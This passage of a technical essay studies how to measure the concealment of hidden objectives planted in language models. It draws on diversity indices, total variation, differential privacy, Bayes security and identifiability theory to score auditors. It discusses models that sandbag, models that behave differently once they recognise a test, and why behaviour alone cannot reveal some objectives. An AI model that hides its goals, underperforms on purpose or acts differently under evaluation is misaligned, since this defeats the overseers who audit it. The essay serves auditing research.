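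At q = ∞, the effective number is one divided by the largest (Zp)_i. This equals 1/V_g if the similarities serve as the gain function and the auditor must choose a candidate from the list. Partial credit and the ecologists' formula therefore give the same effective number when the auditor makes a single guess. At lower values of q, the formula also accounts for the candidates that remain if the guess is wrong.

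Accounting for similarity can reverse which of two sets is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed a survey of six butterfly species in the canopy and undergrowth of an Ecuadorian rainforest. If similarity is ignored, the canopy is at least as diverse as the undergrowth for every q. But 72% of the canopy's butterflies belong to a single genus, compared with 41% in the undergrowth. With a similarity of 1/2 between species of the same genus, the undergrowth is more diverse for every q above about 1. The ranking of two audited models could reverse in the same way if one model's decoys were mostly variants of its true objective.

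The error score, which depends on the probability the auditor gave to the true objective, can also use similarity. Replacing that probability with (Zp)_i, where i is the true objective, lowers the auditor's score from 1 bit to 0.54, and splitting A raises it only to 0.64 instead of 4.3. However, researchers should not tell auditors they will be scored this way, because this score rewards exaggeration. Suppose an auditor is 75% sure of A and 25% sure of B, which have a similarity of 1/2. Lower scores are better, and reporting those probabilities gives an expected score of 0.31 bits, while claiming to be certain of A gives 0.25. It is safer to collect the probabilities under the ordinary error score and apply the similarities afterwards.

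The formula works even without a list of candidates. At q = 2, the effective number is one divided by the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random, so ecologists can measure the diversity of microbes that nobody has sorted into species. Auditing researchers could run an agent many times on one model, ask a judge how similar each pair of written conclusions is, and calculate an effective number of explanations. This would measure only how much the runs disagree, though, and copies of one agent may all make the same mistake.

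### Who decides what is similar

One objection is that these remedies replace one arbitrary choice with another. Someone has to decide how similar A and B are, and the result depends on that decision. At q = 1, the shopping assistant's effective number is 4.0 if the three commercial objectives have nothing in common, 2.3 if their similarity is 1/2, and 1.7 if they are interchangeable. The classes are also debatable. Discouraging the use of rival assistants could count as commercial steering, and a developer trying to find out who tampered with the model would group objectives by beneficiary instead of by harm.

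Leinster and Cobbold admit they chose the butterflies' similarity of 1/2 arbitrarily. They reply that diversity depends on which characteristics someone considers important, so a community can be both genetically diverse and functionally uniform. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) adds that ecologists who leave similarity out are also making a choice, to treat all species as totally different. It suggests that an easier way to choose the similarity between two species is to decide how many effective species there are in a community split equally between them. In an audit, a researcher who thinks an even choice between A and B amounts to 1.33 candidates has chosen a similarity of 1/2, because the effective number for such a pair is 2/(1 + Z), where Z is the similarity.

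Audits with free-text answers already involve this choice. The AuditBench grader that Sheshadri and colleagues used is in effect a gain function that scores each answer 1 or 0, but nobody has written down which answers get which score. If the true behaviour is favouring V and the agent writes "promotes certain brands", the grader has to decide whether that is close enough.

Prasanna and colleagues show how much the grading can matter. They took the 14 AuditBench models trained on documents and then with SFT, and trained a "student" copy of ordinary Llama to imitate each one's answers to everyday requests. An auditor AI then read a sample of a model's answers to questions about itself and described the hidden behaviour without seeing a list of candidates. A judge graded each description as exact, partly right or wrong, or recorded that the auditor had found no hidden behaviour. A partly right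 description identified the topic or target but not how the behaviour worked.

| | Students | Original models |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly right, from 20 answers | 87% | 80% |
| Exactly right, from 50 answers | 49% | 62% |

The students look easier to audit if partly right descriptions count as correct, and harder if they don't. The two rows use different numbers of answers, so the grading may not explain the whole reversal. For the model that protects animals, the auditor typically identified advocacy for animal welfare from the student's answers but missed that the model withholds information from people who might harm animals. Much as in the shopping example, the answers revealed the topic but not the exact behaviour.

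Generous grading also needs a baseline, because ordinary models often invent a hidden goal when pressed for one. When Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on answers from a model with no planted behaviour, up to 16.5% of the student's answers counted as confessions to wanting users to become emotionally attached. Researchers should grade a model with no hidden objective by the same rules. They should also fix the similarities or harm classes before the audit, when nobody yet knows which choice would make the objective look better hidden.

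## Telling candidates apart as observations accumulate

Most of the measures so far use the auditor's probabilities, so they depend on the auditor's prior. Another family of measures requires no prior and compares how the model would behave under each of two candidate objectives.

Suppose that if the shopping assistant's objective is A, favouring vendor V, it names one of V's products in 30% of its replies. If its objective is B, favouring V's parent group, it recommends more brands and names one of V's products in only 20%. Each reply gives the auditor a little evidence about which objective the assistant has.

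### Distance between two candidates

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two candidates give to the same event. If P(o) and Q(o) are the probabilities of observation o under each candidate, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|.

For A and B, the distance is ½ × (|0.3 − 0.2| + |0.7 − 0.8|) = 0.10. It is 0 when the two candidates behave identically, and 1 when a single observation always shows which one produced it.

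*Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who starts with even odds between two candidates can pick the right one with probability at most (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of their replies. After one reply from the shopping assistant, this limit is 55%. Summarising the replies or giving them to a cleverer AI cannot increase the distance.

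He and colleagues used this idea to study AI agents that shop for a user. They invented pairs of customers who needed the same product but had different private circumstances, and a second AI, the observer, tried to tell from the store's records which customer the agent was serving. They report the observer's advantage, which is twice its accuracy minus one and cannot exceed the total variation distance. Even when they told one agent to protect the customer's privacy, the advantage was 0.62, or 81% accuracy. It was still 0.29 in sessions where an AI judge found that the agent disclosed nothing private. In one such session, the agent never mentioned the customer's collapsed pension fund but told the store the customer had "financial difficulties". Similarly, a model with a hidden objective could never confess it in any test and still be easy to identify from its behaviour.

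### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about people, limits the ratio of two probabilities instead of their difference. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the usual definition. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's data and any set S of outputs,

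P(output in S, first database) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, second database).

The same limit can apply to two objectives. The assistant is 1.5 times as likely to name V under objective A as under B, and 1.14 times as likely to omit V under B as under A. The larger ratio sets the limit, so ε is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The two measures can give very different results when an assistant rarely reveals its objective. Suppose the assistant admits its loyalty to V in one reply out of 1,000 under A, never does so under B, and otherwise behaves identically. The total variation distance is 0.001, but the ratio is infinite, so no finite ε can bound it. Ganta and colleagues warn that replacing the ratio with total variation "fails completely to protect privacy", because a small distance still allows a small chance of total exposure.

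The ratio is hard to use in an audit, however. An auditor who has never seen a confession cannot know whether the model never confesses or does so once in a million replies, and ε depends on the difference. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) points out that no method can reliably estimate ε from samples alone. An auditor can estimate total variation from samples, because very rare events hardly affect it.

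### Bayes security

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use total variation to score a whole list of candidates. They start with the error rate of the best possible observer, R*, and divide it by G, the error rate of someone who guesses from the prior alone:

β = R*/G.

A β of 1 means the observations are useless, and a β of 0 means the observer is always right. Bayes security, written β*, is the lowest value of β for any prior. If A and B are equally likely, someone guessing without seeing a reply errs 50% of the time and the best observer of one reply errs 45% of the time, so β is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90.

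Two theorems make β* easy to calculate. The first is that the worst prior always gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the two most distinguishable candidates and zero to the rest. The second is that

β* = 1 − the largest TV between any two candidates.

Adding a third candidate, C, illustrates the first theorem. Under C, the assistant steers customers towards more expensive products, and we assume it names V in 15% of replies. If the three candidates are equally likely, a guesser is wrong 66.7% of the time and the best observer 61.7%, so β is 0.925. If only A and C are possible, and they are equally likely, β falls to 0.85, the lowest value under any prior.

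The score also limits how well an auditor with a different prior can do, because R* is always at least β* × G. If a blind guesser would choose wrongly among these three candidates 60% of the time, even the best auditor would be wrong at least 51% of the time after one reply.

### What a decoy does to the score

Adding C lowered the Bayes security score from 0.90 to 0.85. Adding a decoy can never raise this score, because the pair that was easiest to tell apart is still on the list. Researchers who report Bayes security therefore cannot make a model look better at hiding its objective by padding the list, although padding always raises the number of candidates.

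Adding a candidate objective can easily make the concealment look worse. Suppose the new objective is to answer only in rhyme. One reply is enough to tell this from A, so the distance is 1 and the score drops to zero, although A and B are as hard to tell apart as before. The most distinguishable pair might even be two decoys, such as answering in rhyme and answering in Greek, and then the score doesn't depend on the true objective.

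A decoy has this effect only if it would make the model behave very differently. Restoring the Habsburg monarchy, for example, is an implausible objective, but it might hardly change what an assistant says about headphones. Bayes security can't detect implausible decoys like this one, so the list of candidates still needs to be tested with blind guessers.

For an audit, it is more informative to report the distance from the true objective to each rival separately.

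| Rival to A | Replies that name V | Distance from A | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, favour V's parent group | 20% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C, steer towards dearer products | 15% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| G, weaken the code it writes | 10% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Answer only in rhyme | 10% | 1.00 | 0 |

The most important figure is the distance from A to its nearest rival, B. An auditor who has excluded every other candidate must still choose between A and B, and one reply barely helps to tell them apart. The absurd decoy has its own row and doesn't affect the other rows.

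Researchers could manipulate the nearest distance too, by adding a near-copy of A, such as one that favours V slightly more at weekends. If they sorted the candidates by harm before the audit, they can also report the nearest candidate with a different harm, which in this table is G, at a distance of 0.20.

To measure these distances, researchers can ask the same questions of all the models they trained when checking for overly similar decoys. One reply from each is not enough because a reply is a single draw from everything the model might have said, as *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) explains. However, *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes a test by Gao and colleagues that needed only about ten samples per prompt to detect altered versions of a model, with a median success rate of 77%. When they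 applied it to 31 online services offering Llama models, 11 deviated from the versions Meta had released.

Estimating the size of the difference is harder. A judge's success at telling the two models apart gives only a lower limit on the difference, since a better judge might tell them apart more reliably. A weak judge therefore makes an objective look better hidden than it is.

### A hundred replies

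One reply hardly distinguishes A from B, but an auditor can collect many. The best strategy is to count how often the assistant names V. With 100 independent replies, the auditor should conclude A if the count is 25 or more and B otherwise. This rule is right 89% of the time under A and 87% under B. The distance grows from 0.10 with one reply to about 0.76 with 100, and the score falls from 0.90 to about 0.24.

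How fast the distance grows depends on the kind of clue. The table compares this example with one in which the assistant reveals its objective in 10% of replies under A and never under B.

| Independent replies | Score, V named in 30% or 20% | Score, giveaway in 10% or never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| 400 | 0.02 | Practically 0 |

The scores start out equal, but a single giveaway is conclusive, while a recommendation of V is only slightly more likely under A. The nearest rival after one reply may therefore no longer be the nearest after a hundred. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give an example where the pair with the lowest score changes after just two observations. It makes sense to report the distance for the number of replies an auditor or user would actually see.

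They also prove that if two independent observations have scores of β₁ and β₂, the score for both together is at least β₁ × β₂. After n independent replies with a score of 0.90 each, the combined score is therefore at least 0.90^n. The score in the giveaway example equals this lower bound, so no stronger guarantee is possible from the one-reply score alone.

A tighter limit for the first example needs more detail about the replies. He and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance,

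h² = 1 − Σ √(P(o) × Q(o)),

and prove that the total variation distance after n independent sessions is at most √(2nh²). For the frequency of V's name, h² is 0.0067, compared with 0.051 for the giveaway. After ten replies, the limit on the distance is 0.37, and the true value is 0.30. After 100 replies the limit exceeds 1 and is useless, but a sharper version in their proof, √(1 − (1 − h²)^(2n)), gives 0.86. The score must then be at least 0.14.

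He and colleagues trained the shopping agent to behave the same way for both customers in a pair. The observer's advantage against the trained agent rose from 0.045 after one session to 0.094 after eight. Against the untrained agent, it was 0.83 after one session and 0.93 after four. They note that 0.094 is below 0.045 × √8, or 0.127, but this comparison is only a rough guide because their limit depends on the Hellinger distance, which one session's advantage does not determine. In the giveaway example, the total variation distance nearly doubles from one reply to two.

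Better questions can greatly reduce the number of replies an auditor needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a test succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one. One failure to provoke harm is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to prompts that provoke harm 0.1% of the time on the dangerous model and 0.05% on the safe one. A high success rate on dangerous models is of little value unless the rate on safe models is low. If the test succeeded 85% of the time on safe models, five failures would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the original test.

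### Several audits of the same model

Evidence also accumulates when different people audit the same model. Each audit may leave several candidates standing, while only one survives all of them.

Researchers who study anonymous communication call this an intersection attack. *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (Wolinsky, Syta and Ford, 2013) describes a hypothetical blogger who exposes corruption in a city government and always connects through Tor. An administrator at the local internet provider cannot break Tor, but can look up which customers, possibly thousands, were online at the time of each post. The blogger is in every one of these groups, and the chance that any other customer is too shrinks exponentially with the number of posts, so the administrator can wait until only one customer has been online for every post.

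If the blogger has some chance of posting whenever they are online, a period without a post also provides evidence, because it makes the customers who were online then slightly less likely suspects. Similarly, if a loyalty to V should have shown in a conversation but didn't, an auditor can treat that loyalty as less likely.

Ganta and colleagues describe the same problem for published data and call it a composition attack. In their example, two hospitals separately release anonymised records, and an employer knows that a 28-year-old employee from a certain postcode visited both. Four records match in the first hospital's table and six in the second's, so each table alone gives some protection. But AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so the employer can infer that the employee has it.

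They then tested the attack on two sets of US census data, with occupation as the secret. From each they drew two overlapping samples and anonymised them separately so that every record matched at least four others. Among people who appeared in both samples, combining the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% in one dataset and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for more than 60% in the first dataset and about 95% in the second. Releases that also satisfied l-diversity or t-closeness protected people better but were still vulnerable, because two groups with varied occupations may share only one.

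Two audits of the shopping assistant could have the same result. The first auditor reads conversations about products and concludes that the objective is A, B, C or D. The second looks at the assistant's help with programming and finds that the assistant often suggests a free code library made by V after users have praised it, even though the alternatives are better. This fits A, flattery (E) and weakening the code (G). C doesn't explain the suggestion, because the library is free. The assistant also passes over an equally suitable library from V's parent group, which counts against B.

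| | Candidates that survive | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First audit | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Second audit | A, E, G | 3 |
| Both audits | A | 1 |

In practice, auditors rarely rule out a candidate completely. Suppose all eight candidates were equally likely beforehand, and each auditor divides 96% of the probability equally among the survivors and 4% equally among the rest. If their evidence is independent, they can multiply their probabilities for each candidate and rescale the results to sum to one, which gives A a probability of 86%. The effective set size from entropy is 4.7 for the first audit alone, 3.6 for the second alone, and 1.9 for both together.

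A reader could not predict this from the numbers 4.7 and 3.6. If both auditors had been left with A, B, C and D, the second audit would have ruled out no more candidates. A later reader needs to know which candidates remained after each audit, and how probable they were, to work out how much anonymity is left.

According to *The Cost of Stability* (2026), an intersection attack works when the target appears in every observation and the other candidates appear in only some. The true objective will survive every audit if no auditor wrongly excludes it, while candidates very different from it usually survive some audits and not others. If each of seven decoys had an even chance of surviving any audit, fewer than one would survive three audits on average. But a candidate similar to the true objective, such as B, may fit the evidence in most audits, so repeated audits tend to leave the true objective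 together with the candidates most like it.

The intersection can also be empty. *The Cost of Stability*, which is about attacks on Tor, points out that the target must then have been missing from at least one observation. In an audit, an empty intersection would mean that the true objective was never on the list, or that someone excluded it by mistake, perhaps because the model misled them.

Differential privacy was designed to handle such combinations. If one release satisfies the limit with ε₁ and an independent one with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂, whatever else an attacker knows. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually rather than failing all at once. Neither k-anonymity nor a count of the objectives not yet ruled out has such a rule.

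### When replies are not independent

All the calculations for repeated replies assume that the replies are independent. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so a hundred of them may contain much less evidence than the formula implies.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the usual correction divides the number of answers by

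1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which here is 5.9. The 2,400 answers were therefore worth about 407 independent ones. If the auditor's hundred replies came from five prompts with the same correlation, they would be worth about 17. The score for A and B would then be roughly 0.63 instead of 0.24. Product recommendations have this problem too, and *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias in skincare recommendations, therefore checks its results by resampling whole blocks of related answers.

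Dependence between observations can also make candidates easier to tell apart than the formula implies. Suppose that under one objective the assistant picks vendor V or W at random at the start of a conversation and recommends that vendor throughout, while under another it picks again at random for every reply. Any single reply names V half the time under both objectives, so the distance is zero, and the formula implies that it stays zero as replies accumulate. But two replies from the same conversation always agree under the first objective and agree only half the time under the second, so the distance for two replies is 0.50. An auditor can avoid this mistake by treating each conversation as one observation.

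A more serious difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models rated a random evaluation as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time. This measures whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

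Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and names V in 20% of its replies to them, as it would under B. In the other 20% of test conversations, it behaves normally and names V in 30% of its replies. Its overall rate during the audit is 22%, so the distance from B after one reply shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. After a hundred independent replies, the score would have fallen only to about 0.81, compared with 0.24 in ordinary use.

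If the assistant recognised every test, the score would stay at 1 however many replies the auditor collected. Kaur argues more generally that once a model infers it is under test and adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation, everything the auditor sees depends on that strategy. More replies can make the strategy clearer, but no number of them can reveal more about the objective than the strategy does.

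## When the true objective is not among the candidates

If the true objective is not on the list of candidates, an auditor who has to choose from the list will name a wrong one, even after collecting hundreds of replies from a model that behaves naturally.

Suppose someone deletes objective A (favouring vendor V) from the shopping assistant's eight candidates. The assistant still favours V and gives the same replies. The other seven candidates had a combined probability of 1/2, so each of their probabilities doubles. The last column shows what happens if B and C are deleted too.

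| Candidate | Full list | Without A | Without A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, favour vendor V (true) | 1/2 | – | – |
| B, favour V's parent group | 1/4 | 1/2 | – |
| C, steer towards dearer products | 1/8 | 1/4 | – |
| D, lengthen conversations | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| E, F, G, H | 1/64 each | 1/32 each | 1/8 each |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In all three cases, the auditor is 50% sure of the best guess and has an effective set size of 4. Without A on the list, the auditor names the parent group, which is close. Without A, B and C, the auditor reports that the assistant tries to lengthen conversations, which is a different kind of harm. The entropies match exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but probabilities add up to one over any list, so the auditor can't tell from them that the list is incomplete.

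When the true objective is not among the candidates, more evidence makes the auditor surer of a wrong answer. In the previous section, the assistant named V in 30% of its replies under A, 20% under B and 15% under C. Suppose the true objective is A, but the auditor considers only B and C, and the assistant names V in 30 of 100 replies. These replies are about 80 times as probable under B as under C, so an auditor who started with even odds is now 99% sure of B.

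The auditor could notice the mistake by checking whether B fits the evidence at all. If B were true, the assistant would name V 30 or more times in 100 replies only about 1% of the time. With 120 mentions in 400 replies, the odds in favour of B over C are about 40 million to one, but the chance of so many mentions under B is about one in a million. This check works only if each candidate predicts a definite rate, which a written description such as "favours the parent group" does not do.

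### A unique match may be wrong

Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they publish anonymous records from a sample of the population. Suppose an intruder knows that a neighbour is a divorced 38-year-old doctor and finds exactly one such record. The record may still belong to someone else, because the neighbour may not be in the sample.

Skinner and Elliot (2002), in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, therefore distinguish records that are unique in the sample from people who are unique in the population. They measure the risk as the probability that a unique match is correct:

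θ = (records unique in the sample) / (people in the population who match one of those records).

For example, if three records are unique in the sample and their details fit 1, 4 and 15 people in the population, θ is 3/20, or 15%. Skinner and Elliot tested the measure on 1991 census data for about 450,000 people in one area of Great Britain, using details such as age, occupation and country of birth. With a 2% sample, 4.1% to 4.6% of unique matches were correct.

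The auditor's list is like a sample, and all the objectives a model might have are like the population. Objective A may be the only one on the list that fits the evidence, but if 19 unlisted objectives fit it equally well and are just as plausible, an auditor who names A will be right only 5% of the time.

An agency can estimate θ without seeing the rest of the population. If π is the share of the population in the sample, n₁ the number of combinations of details that appear once and n₂ the number that appear twice, the estimate is

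πn₁ / (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂).

With a 2% sample, 1,000 unique combinations and 200 pairs, the formula gives 4.9%. Pairs lower the estimate because they are evidence that people often share the same details. Similarly, if two listed objectives fit an audit's evidence equally well, that is a sign that unlisted ones may fit too. But the formula requires a random sample that makes up a known share of the population. Researchers don't draw their candidates at random from all possible objectives, and nobody knows what share of them a list contains.

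### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even an auditor who could list every objective might be unable to tell some of them apart. The theory of this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove which differences between reward functions remain invisible however much behaviour an observer sees. For an agent that usually picks better actions over worse ones, in a known random pattern, there are three:

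- **When the reward arrives.** One assistant earns a point when a customer buys V's headphones. Another earns half a point when the customer opens the product page, loses it if the customer leaves, and earns the other half on a sale. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the totals are always equal, so both assistants act alike. This is called potential shaping.
- **How the reward depends on chance.** One assistant earns a point if the customer buys V's product, and another earns half a point for recommending it, whatever the customer does. If customers buy half the time, a recommendation is worth half a point to both.
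- **Rewards in situations that never arise.** An assistant might have a special rule for customers who work for V, but it makes no difference if no such customer can appear.

An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less. If the assistant recommends V every time, the auditor can't tell whether it prefers V slightly or overwhelmingly. The auditor could judge the strength of that preference if the assistant sometimes recommended another brand.

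If two objectives would make a model act identically in every situation, an auditor who sees only behaviour can treat them as one candidate. But a difference that doesn't show up in the audit may matter later. If customers stop buying V's products after release, the assistant rewarded for sales loses its reason to recommend them, while the one rewarded for recommendations still has a reason to. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever actions have different consequences in a new environment, two reward functions that were indistinguishable in the old one can value those actions completely differently. They suggest combining data from several environments, which the auditor could do here by varying how often simulated customers buy.

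These proofs assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, and prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function it is given.

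Armstrong and Mindermann show that an auditor can't identify the true objective just by preferring the simplest explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the agent wants nothing and merely acts as it does. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, an assistant that skilfully helps V behaves exactly like one that wants to ruin V and always picks the worst way of doing it. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the same reversal works there. They conclude that the auditor needs assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality that don't come from its behaviour alone.

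Nobody would suspect the assistant of trying to ruin V, but the same problem occurs in more plausible cases. A model that writes insecure code may be doing so deliberately, or it may be bad at programming. Good code on other tasks is evidence of sabotage only if the auditor assumes that the model would be equally capable on this one.

Tests can distinguish fewer objectives when the model recognises that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an indistinguishability set as all the hypotheses about a model that predict the same distribution of results in a given evaluation. If the model can recognise the evaluation and change its behaviour accordingly, passing shows only that the true hypothesis belongs to this set. The evaluation can still rule out hypotheses that predict different results.

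In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to measure the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Their data are pairs of answers, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the original model. A wide distribution means that many reward functions fit the data, and they track how it narrows as they add more. But they consider only rewards that are weighted sums of features from a fixed network. If the true reward has another form, the distribution can still narrow around a wrong reward.

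They also trained the original model on the inferred reward, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. In a real audit, researchers could compare a model retrained this way with the one under investigation. A poor match would suggest that the inferred objective is wrong or incomplete, but a good match wouldn't rule out other objectives that fit equally well. The check also requires training another model.

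### Models with nothing to find

Candidate lists also often omit the possibility that the model has no hidden objective. AuditBench instructed the agent to identify "the planted behavior", and every target had one, so an agent prone to false alarms on ordinary models would not have scored lower.

Prasanna and colleagues did let their auditor conclude that there was nothing to find. They gave it 50 answers from ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, again without a list of candidates, and repeated this 100 times for each of three prompts given to Llama.

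| Instructions to the ordinary model | Auditor concludes it has no hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Play the assistant PRISM-4 | 53% |
| Be honest about any goals | 49% |
| Do not deny having a goal | 8% |

Otherwise, it usually described the vague goal of keeping users engaged, which ordinary models often invent. The repetitions drew on the same 200 answers per prompt, so the difference between 49% and 53% means little. But false alarms are frequent enough that a positive verdict is weak evidence. Even if the auditor found something in every model with a hidden objective, a positive verdict under the first two prompts would only about double the odds that a model has one. Under the third, it would raise the odds by less than a tenth. A specific finding, such as loyalty to a named company, would be stronger evidence than a vague one.

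Human auditors have made similar mistakes. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability. The other three were benign, with harmless oddities. The team had to state how likely each model was to be deliberately underperforming, which is unusual for an audit. To win, it had to give at least 90% to both underperforming models and no more than 50% to any benign one.

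After up to 160 hours of work, the team had caught one underperforming model, missed the other and accused all three benign ones. Without the benign models, this would have looked like a success rate of one in two. When the team could also retrain the models, it found the underperforming one it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. In an easier trial game, it had missed one underperforming model and accused no benign ones. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, and guessing by coin toss would get at most one right 19% of the time. The game was also about hidden abilities, not hidden objectives.

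Including "no hidden objective" among the candidates can also reveal weaknesses in the evidence. In the shopping example, an assistant with no hidden objective might name V in 10% of its replies, the same rate as an assistant that weakens the code it writes. In that case, no number of conversations about headphones would let the auditor distinguish the two.

The innocent explanation, that V's products are simply good, needs its own prediction. Auditors can get one by asking an ordinary model the same questions. This adds work, and the ordinary model may still have an objective of its own, even though researchers planted none. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in AuditBench. They didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent could find a real fault and get no credit because it wasn't the planted one.

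### Lists without the culprit

An auditor's results on clean models don't show whether the auditor would notice that a real objective is missing from the list. Psychologists test the equivalent with line-ups that don't include the culprit. In an experiment in *Improving face identification of mask-wearing individuals*, people could reject such a line-up, but only 31% did so when the faces were unmasked and 25% when they were masked. Everyone else picked an innocent person, with an average confidence of 57% for unmasked faces and 63% for masked ones. People who correctly rejected the line-up averaged 64%, so confidence was little help in identifying mistakes.

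Researchers could run the same test after replacing the true objective on an auditor's list with another decoy, so that the list's length doesn't reveal the change. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes a similar design in psychology, with line-ups of six innocent people and versions in which the culprit replaces each of them in turn. Every innocent face therefore appears both with and without the culprit.

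Another design controls for how suspicious the suspect looks. In *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection*, participants watched one of two videos and then saw line-ups for the culprits from both. A suspect was guilty for people who had seen that suspect's video and innocent for the others. In an audit, the auditor could examine two models, one that favours V and one that flatters users, using two lists for each model. Each list would contain only one of these two objectives. If the auditor often says "favours V" about the flattering model, the fault lies with the auditor or the list, because that model doesn't favour V.

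These trials need an answer such as "none of these", and its wording matters. Menne and colleagues discouraged rejections by telling some participants that every line-up very likely contained a culprit. In *Diagnosing eyewitness identifications with reaction time‑based Concealed Information Test*, participants could choose "not present" if they were unsure, so that answer didn't distinguish those who had ruled out every face from those who had no idea. An auditor should therefore have separate answers for "the objective is not on this list", "the model has no hidden objective" and "I cannot tell".

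An auditor who always answered "none of these" would pass every trial that leaves the true objective off the list, so researchers also need trials that include it. If they split a fixed number of audits evenly between the two kinds of trial, they have half as many for measuring how often the auditor identifies the true objective when it is listed. The results also depend on which objectives they leave out. An auditor may easily notice when nothing on the list resembles the true objective, but accept a near match, such as V's parent group, if one is listed.

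### Open-world tests

In website fingerprinting research, an attacker watches someone's encrypted Tor traffic and tries to recognise which website they are visiting from the pattern of data. In a closed-world test, the user visits only sites on the attacker's list. In an open-world test, the user may visit any site, and the attacker must recognise visits to unlisted sites.

In a typical design, *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) tested an attack on 9,500 visits to 95 listed sites and one visit to each of 20,000 unlisted sites. The attack's training data also included unlisted sites, as one additional category.

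Attacks that do well in closed-world tests can fail in this setting. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, 2018) considers 100 sensitive pages that each account for one visit in 100,000. Most alarms are then false, as with rare hidden influence, and no known attack had a precision above 1.4%. Wang raised precision to 78% by making the attacks reject doubtful matches, which risks missing more real visits.

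The unlisted examples also have to be realistic. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, point out that automated visits to unlisted sites don't reproduce what real people browse. They used real traffic through a Tor relay instead, without recording who the users were or which sites they visited. An attack can also succeed in an open-world test. When about one visit in 11 was to a listed page, the best attack caught 92.2% of those visits with a precision of 95.6%.

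An open-world audit would include models with listed objectives, models with unlisted ones and models with none. Training enough models would be expensive, and the researchers would still have to invent the unlisted objectives. Commercial models would be a more realistic background, but nobody knows which of them have hidden objectives. Shadbeh and colleagues have a milder form of this problem, since some of their users may have visited a listed page. They can reasonably assume that such visits are rare, but an auditor can't assume the same about hidden objectives in commercial models, because how common they are is what the auditor wants to find out.

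### Probability for unlisted objectives

An auditor could reserve some probability for objectives that nobody has listed. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each candidate, and "something else" is too vague to give one. *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces a debate in which the statistician George Barnard makes this objection. Dennis Lindley replies that a posterior applies only to the hypotheses suggested so far, and that statisticians can add a new one when somebody thinks of it.

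The shopping example shows how much depends on the missing prediction. Suppose A is not on the list. Before the audit, the auditor assigns a 20% probability to unlisted objectives and divides the other 80% equally among the seven remaining candidates.

| Assumed fit of unlisted objectives to the evidence | Probability of an unlisted objective | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| As good as A's | 64% | 18% |
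| As good as the average of the seven | 20% | 40% |
| As poor as flattery's | 5% | 47% |

The same replies can make an unlisted objective the leading explanation or almost rule it out, depending on an assumption that the replies provide no evidence for or against. The initial 20% is also a judgement. To estimate it, researchers would need a record of how often the hidden objectives of real models were missing from auditors' lists. Trials with test models can't supply that figure, because researchers decide how often to leave the true objective out.

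Researchers who compare theories of consciousness face the same difficulty. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) considers reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X", but argues that it is unclear how much to reserve or what such a theory would predict. It presents its results as an assessment based only on current theories.

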